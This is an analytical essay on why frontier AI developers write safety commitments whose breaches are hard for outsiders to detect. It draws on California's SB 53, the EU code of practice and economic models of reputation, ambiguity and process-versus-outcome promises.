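# Why AI developers make safety commitments whose breaches are hard to detect, and how outsiders can demand checkable ones

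## What counts as a commitment, a breach and a detectable breach

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish promises about safety. They promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to guard it against theft, or to stop work on it if the risks grow too large. Such a promise is a *commitment*, meaning a public statement by a developer that it will or will not do something related to safety. Until recently no law required these statements, and developers still write most of the wording themselves.

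Two safety commitments can easily look alike to a reader who skims them yet differ greatly in how anyone would find out that the developer had broken them. For example, one developer writes, "We will test models thoroughly," while another writes, "We will publish test results for every model on the day of its public release."

### Where the promises come from

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their systems before release. The first *safety framework* appeared that September. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more have joined them since. Twelve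 companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Three questions about a broken promise

The *breach condition* of a commitment is the set of facts that would mean the developer has broken it. The condition is easy to state for the promise to publish test results: a model is open to the public, the day of its release has ended, and no test results for it have appeared. Nobody can state the condition for the promise to test thoroughly without first deciding what "thoroughly" means. A developer that ran no tests has plainly broken that promise. But if it tested for two weeks and an independent expert would have wanted three months, two honest people with access to every internal record could still disagree about whether it broke the promise.

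A developer can break a promise without outsiders being able to see that it did. An *outsider* is anyone without routine access to the developer's internal records, such as a regulator, a customer, an investor, a journalist or a watchdog group. Even outsiders who can see a breach may be unable to prove it to a court. Contract theorists call a fact *observable* if the parties concerned can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a third party.

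Suppose the developer that promised thorough testing runs no tests. It has broken the promise on any reading of "thorough", but outsiders may not notice, because testing happens on the company's own computers and an untested model can look much like a tested one. If two employees then tell a reporter what happened, readers have good reason to believe them, so the breach becomes roughly observable. A court would still want the test logs, which the company holds.

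California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets developers redact parts of the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The public cannot see the redacted information, though a lawsuit might still reveal it.

For the promise to publish test results on release day, the three questions have nearly the same answer. The release is public, anyone can check whether the results are on the website, and a dated copy of the website is decent evidence for a court. People could still argue over whether a small update to an old model counts as a model, whether a preview for a few hundred customers counts as a public release, or whether one line in a table counts as test results. Careful drafting can prevent most of these disputes, but it cannot make the tests good. A developer could keep this promise for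 years while publishing the results of weak tests, and a developer that made the vaguer promise could be testing very well. Outsiders can use a checkable promise to find out whether the developer kept its word, but they may care more about how good its tests are.

Each signatory to the Seoul agreement promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, so failing to publish one by then would be a clear breach. Six of the signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, are missing from METR's December 2025 list. This does not prove a breach, because a company may have published something that METR did not count as a framework. But an outsider can identify these possible breaches by comparing two public lists, without the companies' help. The agreement also required signatories to explain "how, if at all," external actors take part in assessing their models,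 so a signatory that involves nobody and says so has fully kept that promise.

### How visible a breach is

Few promises are perfectly checkable or perfectly opaque, so it helps to have a measure of degree. *Monitorability* is how much likelier outsiders are to see evidence of breach when a developer has broken a commitment than when it has kept it. Write E for the event that outsiders see such evidence. Then one simple way to put a number on monitorability is

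M = P(E | broken) − P(E | kept).

The second term, the rate of false alarms, matters as much as the first. The evidence outsiders might take as a sign that a developer had not tested thoroughly is most likely users discovering after release that the model gives dangerous advice. But careful testing also misses things, and a careless developer may be lucky. If, purely for illustration, users make such a discovery 30 per cent of the time when testing was careless and 20 per cent of the time when it was careful, monitorability is 0.10. For the promise to publish on release day, if outsiders notice missing results 95 per cent of the time, and wrongly report results missing 2 per cent of the time because they looked on the wrong page, monitorability is 0.93.

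A *false alarm* occurs when outsiders conclude that a developer has broken a commitment it kept. A commitment that produces many false alarms is hard to monitor, however visible its breaches are, because apparent signs of a breach are then weak evidence that one occurred.

### The if-then form

Many of the promises in safety frameworks are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes their general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough that he would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. Once a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting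 such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who think such a capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can agree to the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little more than some testing. The form has spread widely. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

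An if-then commitment is breached when the model has the capability and the safeguard is missing, so an outsider needs evidence of both. The *trigger*, the event or finding that makes the commitment apply, is hard to establish even from inside the company. Nobody can run the direct experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the easier test probably cannot do the harder task, but the developer learns much less from a good score. A poor score can also mislead, because a model may show an ability only when testers prompt it differently or give it better tools.

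The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that a developer can allow for this by leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer can also make the commitment easier to monitor, because the safeguards can then depend on a model's recorded test score instead of a disputed claim about what the model could do. Outsiders could check the score if the developer published it.

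The safeguard half of these commitments varies just as much. In mid-2024, OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. An outsider who learned that a Google model had crossed a level would still not have known which safeguard to expect. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

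A developer cannot break an if-then commitment until its trigger occurs. So when nothing happens in public, outsiders cannot tell whether the model stayed below the threshold, crossed it and received the safeguards, or crossed it without their hearing of it.

### What the law requires

Part of this is no longer voluntary in California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law sets the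 threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 also comes close to writing the promise about release-day results into law. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. However, it need not publish the full assessments, and it may redact the summaries to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

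A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or watchdog group that spots a breach has to persuade that office to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The developer may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because developers must follow the frameworks they write, they have a reason to draft them cautiously.

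New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but by late November 2026 its main attempts were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

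The European Union's code of practice asks developers for a similar document. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory's framework must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier requires, which follows the same if-then form. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

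But developers send their European frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, and publish summarised versions only "as necessary", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A European regulator may therefore be able to see a breach that a journalist cannot. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

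### Reputation, and who chooses the signal

For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Where penalties are that small, or where no law applies, enforcement depends mostly on reputation. In theory, a developer keeps its commitments because it expects to lose customers, staff, investors or the goodwill of regulators if it breaks them.

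This works only if a breach produces a signal. Let L be what the developer loses when outsiders see evidence of breach, and g what it gains by breaking the promise, perhaps a month's lead over a competitor. Since some of the loss would come through false alarms even if the developer behaved well, breaking the promise adds only M × L to its expected loss. Reputation deters the breach when

M × L > g.

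Suppose L is 50 and g is 20, in any units. With the illustrative figures above, a developer that breaks its promise to test thoroughly expects to lose 5 and gain 20. If it breaks its promise to publish on release day, it expects to lose 46.5 and gain the same 20. The public would punish either breach equally if it detected it, so the difference in expected loss comes only from the wording of the promises.

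There is some reason to think that L is above zero. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which developers often responded to public assessments, particularly where their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators. That research concerns assessments in general and is less informative about how outsiders would learn of a particular breach. In their own study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and they concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether developers have kept their commitments. The scores rest on the researchers' judgement and on what the documents contain, so they do not show how the companies behave, but the documents are the right evidence for what an outsider could check.

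AI developers partly decide M, which the simple version of the reputational story treats as given. They choose the wording of their promises and much of what they publish afterwards. Even under SB 53, a developer defines its own capability thresholds, and its framework sets out how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to require a new report. Singer and colleagues describe the California approach as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government verifies their claims. The thesis to be tested is that this arrangement lets developers help choose the signal outsiders use to monitor them, and that developers, knowing this, tend to choose a weak one.

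## Why a developer may prefer a promise that is hard to check

Safety promises are likely to be weak signals because a developer gets credit for a promise on the day it publishes it, while keeping the promise becomes a burden only later, if at all. If the developer then breaks the promise, it suffers only if somebody notices. A developer that writes its own promises can therefore look for wording that earns most of the credit and makes a breach hard to notice, provided its audience doesn't give it much less credit for such wording.

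### The premises

Developers seem to expect credit for their promises, since several published safety frameworks before any law required one. That credit may come from customers, from staff who would rather not work for a reckless employer, or from officials deciding whether to regulate. It probably shrinks as promises become compulsory. Every large developer in California must now have a framework, so having one no longer sets a company apart, and any credit has to come from what the framework commits it to.

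The developer also has no reason to break a promise unless keeping it sometimes hurts the developer. Holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one clearly does, but publishing an existing table of test results usually doesn't, unless the results are embarrassing. If this argument is right, vague wording should appear mainly in promises to halt or delay, and much less in promises that do the developer little harm to keep.

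Developers are generally punished only for breaches that are detected, but detection depends on more than a promise's wording. Employees often know what happened, and some of them talk. Outsiders also sometimes punish a developer that did nothing wrong. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, describes a model by the economist Matthew Canzoneri in which this regularly happens to a central bank. The public cannot tell whether inflation came from the bank's intentions or from a bad forecast, so it punishes any inflation above a threshold by expecting high inflation for a while. This threat keeps the bank from ever cheating, but bad forecasts still sometimes push inflation over the threshold. The public then punishes a bank it knows to be honest, because the bank would start cheating if the punishments stopped.

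Developers do choose most of the wording, even where California's law or the European code of practice tells them what a framework must cover.

The most doubtful premise is that the audience fails to discount weak wording. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording by reading the published frameworks, and anyone else could do the same. But a careful comparison takes time, and a customer choosing a chatbot has little reason to make one. Many people will notice only that a company has a safety policy. A regulator with full-time staff may discount weak wording much more heavily, so the premise could hold for customers but not for regulators.

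### A small model

A little algebra shows how large the discount has to be. Suppose a promise earns credit B when the developer makes it. With probability p it binds, meaning that its trigger occurs, and keeping it then costs c. If outsiders judge that the developer broke a binding promise, the developer loses L. They reach that judgement with probability q if the developer did break it and with probability f if it did not, so q − f is the promise's monitorability. A developer that cares only about these payoffs compares c + fL, the cost of keeping the promise, with qL, the cost of breaking it. It keeps the promise when

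(q − f)L ≥ c.

This is the earlier condition for reputation to deter a breach, with c as the gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.3, c = 10, L = 40 and B = 5. For a vague promise, let q = 0.1 and f = 0. Then (q − f)L is 4, which is less than c, so the developer breaks the promise whenever it binds. Its expected payoff is 5 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.8. For a checkable promise, let q = 0.8 and f = 0. Then (q − f)L is 32, which is more than c, so the developer keeps the promise, and its expected payoff is 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2. The developer therefore does better with the vague promise.

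Both figures apply only if the two promises earn the same credit. If the audience cuts the vague promise's credit by a little over a third, to below 3.2, that promise yields less than 2 and the developer prefers the checkable one. A smaller cut is enough when triggers are rare, because a developer that thinks it will almost never have to stop work gives up little by plainly promising to stop. If p were 0.05, a cut of 0.3, or 6 per cent of the credit, would be enough.

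Suppose that when the checkable promise binds and the developer keeps it, outsiders wrongly conclude 5 per cent of the time that the developer broke it. The developer still keeps the promise, because 0.75 × 40 = 30 exceeds the cost of 10, but these false alarms reduce its payoff to 5 − 0.3 × (10 + 0.05 × 40) = 1.4. A developer that always keeps its word, whatever the payoffs, would get 5 − 3 = 2 from the vague promise, because it bears the cost of keeping it but faces no false alarms. It therefore also prefers the vague promise, even though it would behave the same way under either, so vague wording alone does not show bad faith.

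| Promise | q | f | Developer | If the promise binds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.1 | 0 | Follows the payoffs | Breaks it | 3.8 |
| Vague | 0.1 | 0 | Always keeps its word | Keeps it | 2.0 |
| Checkable | 0.8 | 0 | Either | Keeps it | 2.0 |
| Checkable | 0.8 | 0.05 | Either | Keeps it | 1.4 |

The honest developer's preference for the vague promise depends heavily on the assumption that vague promises produce no false alarms. If the false alarm rate were 20 per cent, the illustrative figure used earlier for the promise to test thoroughly, the honest developer would get 5 − 0.3 × (10 + 0.2 × 40) = −0.4 from the vague promise and would much rather make the checkable one. Vague wording protects an honest developer only if it makes accusations rarer or less believable.

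### Central banks that choose imprecise control

In the 1980s, economists studying central banks developed the idea that an institution might want to be hard to read. The bank in their models dislikes inflation, but it can raise employment for a while by producing more inflation than the public expected. In Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, the bank's priorities shift over time between employment and stable prices, and only the bank knows its current priorities. The public tries to infer them from the growth of the money supply. But the bank controls the money supply imprecisely, so a jump in money growth may reflect new priorities or a control error. When the bank can choose how precise its control will be, it does not always choose the most precise control available.

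This is a surprising result, because the public in the model has rational expectations and the bank cannot fool it on average. Rogoff gives a one-period example that shows where the gain comes from. Let π be inflation and e the inflation that the public expects, and let the bank's loss be

−x(π − e) + π²/2,

where x is how much the bank currently values a surprise. The bank takes e as given, so it always sets π equal to x. Suppose x is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the public sees x before it forms its expectations, it expects exactly what it gets. The bank's loss is then 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2, an average of 1.

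If the public cannot see x, it expects inflation of 1. When x is 2, inflation is 1 higher than expected, and the surprise is worth 2 to the bank, which offsets the harm from the inflation. When x is 0, inflation is 1 lower than expected, but the bank does not care about surprises then. Its loss is 0 in both cases. Hiding its priorities helps the bank because inflation is higher than expected when the bank most values that surprise, and lower than expected when it minds least. Cukierman and Meltzer find that a bank is more likely to choose ambiguity if its objectives are more uncertain and if it cares less about the future.

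Something similar can happen with a safety promise if the cost of keeping it varies. Suppose p, L and B keep their invented values, but c is 1 half the time and 25 the other half. Only the developer learns which, and only after writing the promise. Suppose the audience is fully rational and gives credit in proportion to the chance that the developer will keep a binding promise. With q at 0.8 and no false alarms, the developer keeps the checkable promise at either value of c, because 32 is more than 25. Since c averages 13, the developer's expected payoff is 5 − 0.3 × 13 = 1.1.

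The developer keeps the vague promise only when c is 1. The audience foresees this and halves the credit to 2.5. The developer's expected cost is 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.75, which leaves it with 1.75, so it still prefers the vague promise. An inattentive audience makes vague wording more attractive, but a developer may prefer it even when the audience pays full attention. It accepts less credit in return for the freedom to drop the promise when keeping it would be very expensive. This freedom can be harmless, and economists who study contracts give efficiency reasons for leaving terms vague. It is more worrying in a promise to withhold dangerous models, because the most capable models would often earn the most.

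The analogy with central banks has limits. A central bank acts repeatedly, so the public can learn about it from a long series of figures, while outsiders have much less to learn from a developer that may face the decision to halt a release only a few times. The bank also gains by surprising people, whereas a developer that skips an expensive safeguard saves the money whether or not anyone is surprised.

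The result about imprecise control is fragile even for central banks. The bank in Cukierman and Meltzer's model does not mind swings in employment, or inflation caused by its own control errors. In *The Equilibrium Degree of Transparency and Control in Monetary Policy*, Faust and Svensson gave the bank a more standard loss function, under which it dislikes both, and computed its choice for 100,000 combinations of parameters. If the bank had to choose its precision permanently, it preferred imprecise control in 1.3 per cent of a broad range of cases, compared with 95.1 per cent under the original loss function. If it could choose again each period, it never preferred imprecise control. These percentages are shares of the cases Faust and Svensson tested, not estimates of how many real central banks would make each choice.

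Faust and Svensson found a stronger case for secrecy than for imprecision. When they fixed the bank's precision and let it choose, once and for all, how much to reveal about its control errors, it preferred full transparency in 79.5 per cent of the broad range and the least possible in 18.6 per cent. In a narrower range, where the bank was very patient and had no average bias towards inflation, it always preferred the least possible. They concluded that a central bank would probably combine the best control it could manage with very little transparency, and thought that the Federal Reserve and Germany's Bundesbank had done so.

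For an AI developer, the equivalent of imprecise control would be sloppy testing, which leaves both outsiders and the developer unsure what the model can do. A developer that tests well but publishes little can keep outsiders uninformed without losing that knowledge itself. Unless testing is what makes the promise expensive to keep, this work gives more reason to expect developers to withhold results than to test badly.

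### Politicians who blur their preferences

Alesina and Cukierman (1987), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, reach a related result for elections. A party in office wants to carry out its preferred policy and also win the next election. It chooses a policy x, but voters see only the result, z = x + u, where u is random noise. They use the result to guess what the party would do with another term. At the start of its term, before it learns exactly what its preferences will be, the party decides how large the noise tends to be.

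If there is no noise between a party's policy and its results, voters can infer the party's preferences from the results. The party then gains nothing by pretending to be more moderate than it is, so it carries out the policy it likes best and accepts whatever chance of winning that gives it. With some noise, a moderate policy makes the party look more moderate, so it can give up some of what it wants for a better chance of winning. The drawback is that results stray from what the party intended. Alesina and Cukierman show that, for some parameter values, the party is still better off with some noise, even if voters dislike uncertainty, as long as they don't dislike it too much.

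The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle found in 1972 that politicians who face risk-averse voters never choose to be ambiguous. Alesina and Cukierman attribute the difference between his result and theirs to his assumption that politicians care only about holding office. In their model, the party benefits from ambiguity because it wants both the voters' support and a policy that many of those voters would not choose.

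AI developers are in a fairly similar position. They want the public's trust, and they want to release models on their own schedule. Outsiders see the releases and any later incidents, but much less of the care that went into the releases. Developers also write many of their promises before they know how hard those promises will be to keep. This timing matters in Alesina and Cukierman's model, because a party that chose the level of noise after learning its preferences would reveal them through that choice. Similarly, a developer that loosened its wording just after a worrying test result would reveal something about that result.

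Alesina and Cukierman also consider a party that controls policy precisely but gives voters only a vague idea of its preferences. Such a party has an even stronger incentive to be ambiguous, because ambiguity helps it win votes without weakening its control over policy. This agrees with Faust and Svensson's finding that secrecy is easier to explain than imprecise control.

When outsiders punish a developer for breaking a stated promise, the developer has more reason to keep it if breaches are easier to see. The election model's finding that noise makes the party behave more moderately therefore does not apply here. That finding depends on voters trying to work out the party's preferences, because a party whose preferences are already plain has nothing to gain by acting against them.

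### Choosing how much to promise

A developer chooses both how much to promise and how visible a breach would be. *Credibility Dynamics and Inflation Expectations* (Kostadinov and Roldán, 2021) studies a government that announces a path for inflation and is then free to ignore it. The public thinks there is some chance that the government is a stubborn type that does exactly what it announced. Each period, people compare inflation with the target and revise that belief, allowing for the government's imperfect control over inflation. A government that is not stubborn still has a reason to stay close to its target, because doing so keeps people thinking it might be stubborn.

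Such a government avoids the most ambitious inflation targets. A lower target is more tempting to overshoot, so the government expects to lose its reputation faster after announcing one. In Kostadinov and Roldán's simulations, it tends to announce a gradual fall in inflation that stops short of zero, whereas a government that could bind itself would cut inflation to almost nothing within about a year and a half. When the simulated government controls inflation less precisely, overshooting is harder to detect, and the government announces less ambitious plans and sticks to them less closely.

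Making a grander promise when nobody can check it does not help the government in this model, because people understand that poor visibility weakens its resolve and adjust their expectations to match. A less attentive audience might be more impressed. The simulations also fix the noise in advance, so they do not show whether the government would have chosen it. But they do suggest that developers may promise less, and more vaguely, when outsiders cannot see much, possibly because they promise only what they expect to keep.

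In *Rules without Commitment*, Dovis and Kirpalani (2019) distinguish the rule-writer from the policymaker who has to follow the rule. The policymaker either always follows the rule or follows it only when doing so is advantageous, and nobody else knows which. They call a rule transparent if deviations from it are easy to detect, and opaque if they are hard to detect. They find that a rule-writer who wants the best outcome for society should choose a transparent rule when the policymaker's reputation is poor, because fear of exposure then deters an opportunist from breaking it. When the policymaker's reputation is very good, the rule-writer should choose an opaque rule.

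The economic case for opacity depends on exposure doing damage. For instance, banks take more risks once they learn that their regulator will bail out failing banks, so society does better on average if people remain unsure whether it will. It is harder to see why customers or regulators would be better off not knowing that an AI developer breaks its promises, since customers could use that knowledge to buy elsewhere and regulators could use it to tighten the rules.

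### Would a rational audience reward the checkable promise?

An honest developer could seemingly solve this problem easily by making a promise that anyone can check. A rational audience would give that developer more credit and think less of developers that refused to do the same, so vague wording would gradually disappear. This reasoning resembles the theory that audiences read silence as bad news.

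Monetary policy offers some support for the idea that a checkable promise can stand in for trust. A government that pegs its exchange rate to another currency makes a promise that people can check by looking up a price. Canavan and Tommasi (1997), in *On the Credibility of Alternative Exchange-Rate Regimes*, use this ease of monitoring to explain why pegs are thought to impose discipline. In *Visibility and Credibility in the Political Economy of Reform*, they argue that governments choose strategically how visible their policies are, and that those more committed to reform choose more visible ones. Using estimates for 170 economies between 1950 and 2019, Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024) find that committing to a peg persistently lowers inflation and raises growth, and that less credible countries gain more. This is the pattern one would expect if checkable promises can replace trust, although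 visibility cannot explain the whole benefit because a peg also ties a country to another central bank's policy.

Broz argues in *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* that governments tend to make the more transparent kind of monetary commitment where the political system is opaque, to make up for what the public can't otherwise see. AI companies do most of their safety work out of public view, so by the same reasoning they should gain a good deal from promises that outsiders can check.

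Dovis and Kirpalani also study a policymaker that chooses its own rule, which is closer to a developer's position. A policymaker that always keeps its word can reveal this by choosing a strict rule that an opportunist would not follow. They show that this happens when the policymaker's reputation is already high. It also happens when its reputation is low, if both types are patient enough that the reliable one will give something up now for a better reputation later, but not so patient that the opportunist copies it.

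The same kind of sorting can occur with the invented numbers. Suppose one developer is so desperate to catch up with its rivals that it would lose 40 instead of 10 by keeping the promise. With q at 0.8 and f at 0.05, it would break the promise even if the promise were checkable. Its expected payoff would be 5 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = −4.6, so it would do better to promise nothing. A developer that would lose only 10 makes the promise and expects 1.4. The audience can therefore tell the two apart if it notices which kind of promise each has made.

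Developers may instead all settle on vague wording, which game theorists call pooling. Suppose a share s of developers always keep their word, the rest choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, and keeping the promise costs everyone 10. The audience is rational and again gives credit in proportion to the chance that a developer will keep its promise. If everyone uses vague wording, the vague promise earns 5s in credit. A checkable promise earns the full 5, because both kinds of developer would keep it, and its payoff is 1.4 after the cost of false alarms. An honest developer's payoff from the vague promise is 5s − 3, so it prefers vague wording only if s is above 0.88.

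So if the audience thinks nine in ten developers are honest, no developer gains by being the first to make a checkable promise. But if it thinks only six in ten are honest, the honest developers do better by switching. The audience then takes vague wording as a sign of opportunism and stops trusting it, so the opportunists have to switch too. High trust in the industry can therefore help keep its promises vague. Pooling on vague promises also depends on false alarms. If f were zero, the checkable promise would be worth 2, and honest developers would prefer it whenever the audience had any doubt about the industry.

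Even with nine honest developers in ten, checkable promises could be the norm. If every developer wrote them, and the audience assumed that any vague promise came from an opportunist, no developer would gain by becoming vague. Vague promises and checkable ones are therefore both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by departing from the convention alone. Rogoff complained that reputational models of monetary policy often have many equilibria and give no good reason to expect people to settle on the best one. He also suggested that a central bank might benefit from obscuring its behaviour if it was stuck in a bad equilibrium, but not if the economy had settled on low inflation. Which convention AI developers follow may depend less on their honesty than on what their largest customers and regulators treat as normal.

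## Promises about process and promises about outcomes

A developer that makes a *process promise* commits to carrying out a procedure, such as running a set of tests or holding a review before release. An *outcome promise* is a commitment to a result, such as keeping the risk from a model below a stated level.

Promising processes instead of outcomes does not always make a developer's breaches harder to detect. A developer's tests and reviews take place inside the company, while any harm from a dangerous model would happen outside it. But developers carry out some processes in public, and outsiders cannot observe many of the outcomes they care about. The clauses in this table come from frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, and they cover all four combinations of process or outcome and observable or hidden.

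| | Outsiders could see a breach | Outsiders would probably miss a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Process promise | OpenAI will "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments | Naver will evaluate its models every three months, or when their performance has increased sixfold |
| Outcome promise | Anthropic will have no non-disparagement contracts that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns about it | Anthropic's safety and security measures "will keep risks below acceptable levels" |

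OpenAI's clause is about publishing results, so anyone can look for them, although people could argue about which deployments are "major". Outsiders noticed when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently broke a similar promise. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but Fortune reported in July 2025 that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The clause from Naver, a South Korean internet company, is more precise than OpenAI's because it gives an interval, but outsiders can't see whether Naver ran an evaluation this quarter.

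Anthropic's clause about contracts is a promise about an outcome, the absence of a certain kind of contract. A former employee who produced such a contract would have strong evidence of a breach. Outsiders cannot tell when a risk is no longer "acceptable", because none of the twelve frameworks expresses the risk its developer will tolerate as a probability and a severity.

Outsiders can't learn how dangerous a model is from the clause about contracts. But a developer could make a checkable promise about a model's outcomes, such as that no more than 1 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) would succeed in a specified test. Outsiders could then run the test on the public model and count the successes. Stelling and colleagues gave no developer a score above 10 per cent for measurable safeguard thresholds of this kind.

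### What a developer gains by promising a process

Suppose a developer promises to test every model, before release, for its ability to help people make biological weapons. It tests a model, gets a worrying result, decides the result isn't serious enough to block release, and releases the model. Someone then uses the model to make a weapon. Even if outsiders learn everything that went wrong, they can't point to a breach, because the developer promised only to test. If the developer had promised that its model would not help anyone make a weapon, the same events would have broken the promise.

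A process is also largely within the developer's control. The company can hire testers and schedule reviews, but it cannot control how clever attackers will be or what a new model will be able to do. This matters even to honest developers. In California, where a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, a careful company that promised results could be penalized for events it could not control.

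Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two ways an organisation's formal policies can fail to serve their purpose. In policy-practice decoupling, the organisation adopts a policy but does not follow it, as when a developer skips the tests it promised. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal, as when a developer runs every test and files every report without making its models any less dangerous.

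Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more accountability, because organisations then find it harder to ignore their own policies. They also expect it where results are hard to measure. Both conditions apply to AI safety. The people involved may still sincerely believe that the procedures work.

Better monitoring of a process promise does not solve this problem. Outsiders who could see every test would learn that the developer had kept its word, but they might wrongly infer that its models were safe. Auditors can face the same limit. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews about once a year, but restricts them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

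Monitoring a process can even make matters worse if it distracts the developer from more useful work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw attention away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. If the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

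Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety team has 100 hours. It spends t hours on tests that the company publishes and s hours on work that outsiders never see, such as following up odd results. Together, this work reduces risk by √t + √s units. An even split reduces risk by about 14.1 units. If the company gets credit only for published tests, and the team therefore spends all its time on them, the reduction is 10 units.

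Giving credit for published tests can still improve safety, because without it the company might pay for fewer hours. If it paid for only 40 and the team split them evenly, the reduction would be about 8.9, less than if the team spent 100 hours entirely on published tests. The effect of credit on safety therefore depends on how much extra work it leads the company to fund and how much unseen work it displaces.

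### When a process is the better thing to promise

An outcome promise gives a developer little reason to take care if bad outcomes are rare. Suppose a developer promises that nobody will cause a catastrophe with its model. Taking care costs the developer c. A catastrophe happens with probability a if the developer is careful and b if it is careless, and the developer then loses L. Everyone notices a catastrophe. A developer that cares only about these costs will be careful when

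(b − a)L ≥ c.

This has the same form as the condition for keeping a process promise, with b and a in place of the probabilities that outsiders accuse a guilty and an innocent developer. If c is still 10 and L is still 40, and a is 0.01 and b is 0.05, then (b − a)L is only 1.6. That is less than c, so the developer does not take care, even though carelessness makes a catastrophe five times as likely and nobody could miss the breach. L would have to be at least 250 for the promise to change the developer's behaviour.

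The corresponding figure for the checkable process promise in the earlier example was 30, even after allowing for false alarms, well above the cost of 10. If the promised process makes a catastrophe less likely, the public is safer with that promise than with an outcome promise whose breach everyone would see.

A developer would lose more from a catastrophe than from a missing report. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the damage to other people could be much greater than that.

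Luck also makes outcomes poor evidence of how a developer behaved. With the same figures, 95 per cent of careless developers would avoid a catastrophe, and 1 per cent of careful ones would still have one. If an outsider initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless, seeing no catastrophe should raise the probability they assign to its being careful from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late for the victims. Outsiders can check some processes before anything goes wrong.

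Regulators in other industries have faced the same difficulty. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three approaches. A regulator can require particular technology, set limits on results, or require firms to plan how they will manage their risks, which is called management-based regulation. Requiring technology works best when firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and limiting results works best when the regulator can measure them. Management-based regulation is most useful when firms differ and results are hard to measure. For example, a regulator may require food processors to work out where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

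AI developers fit this description fairly well. They use different methods, know much more about their models than regulators do, and are trying to prevent events that may never have happened before. California's requirement that developers write and follow a framework is a form of management-based regulation. The weakness of this approach is that a firm can produce a plan without taking the planning seriously. A regulator then has to judge whether the plan is any good, which may take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

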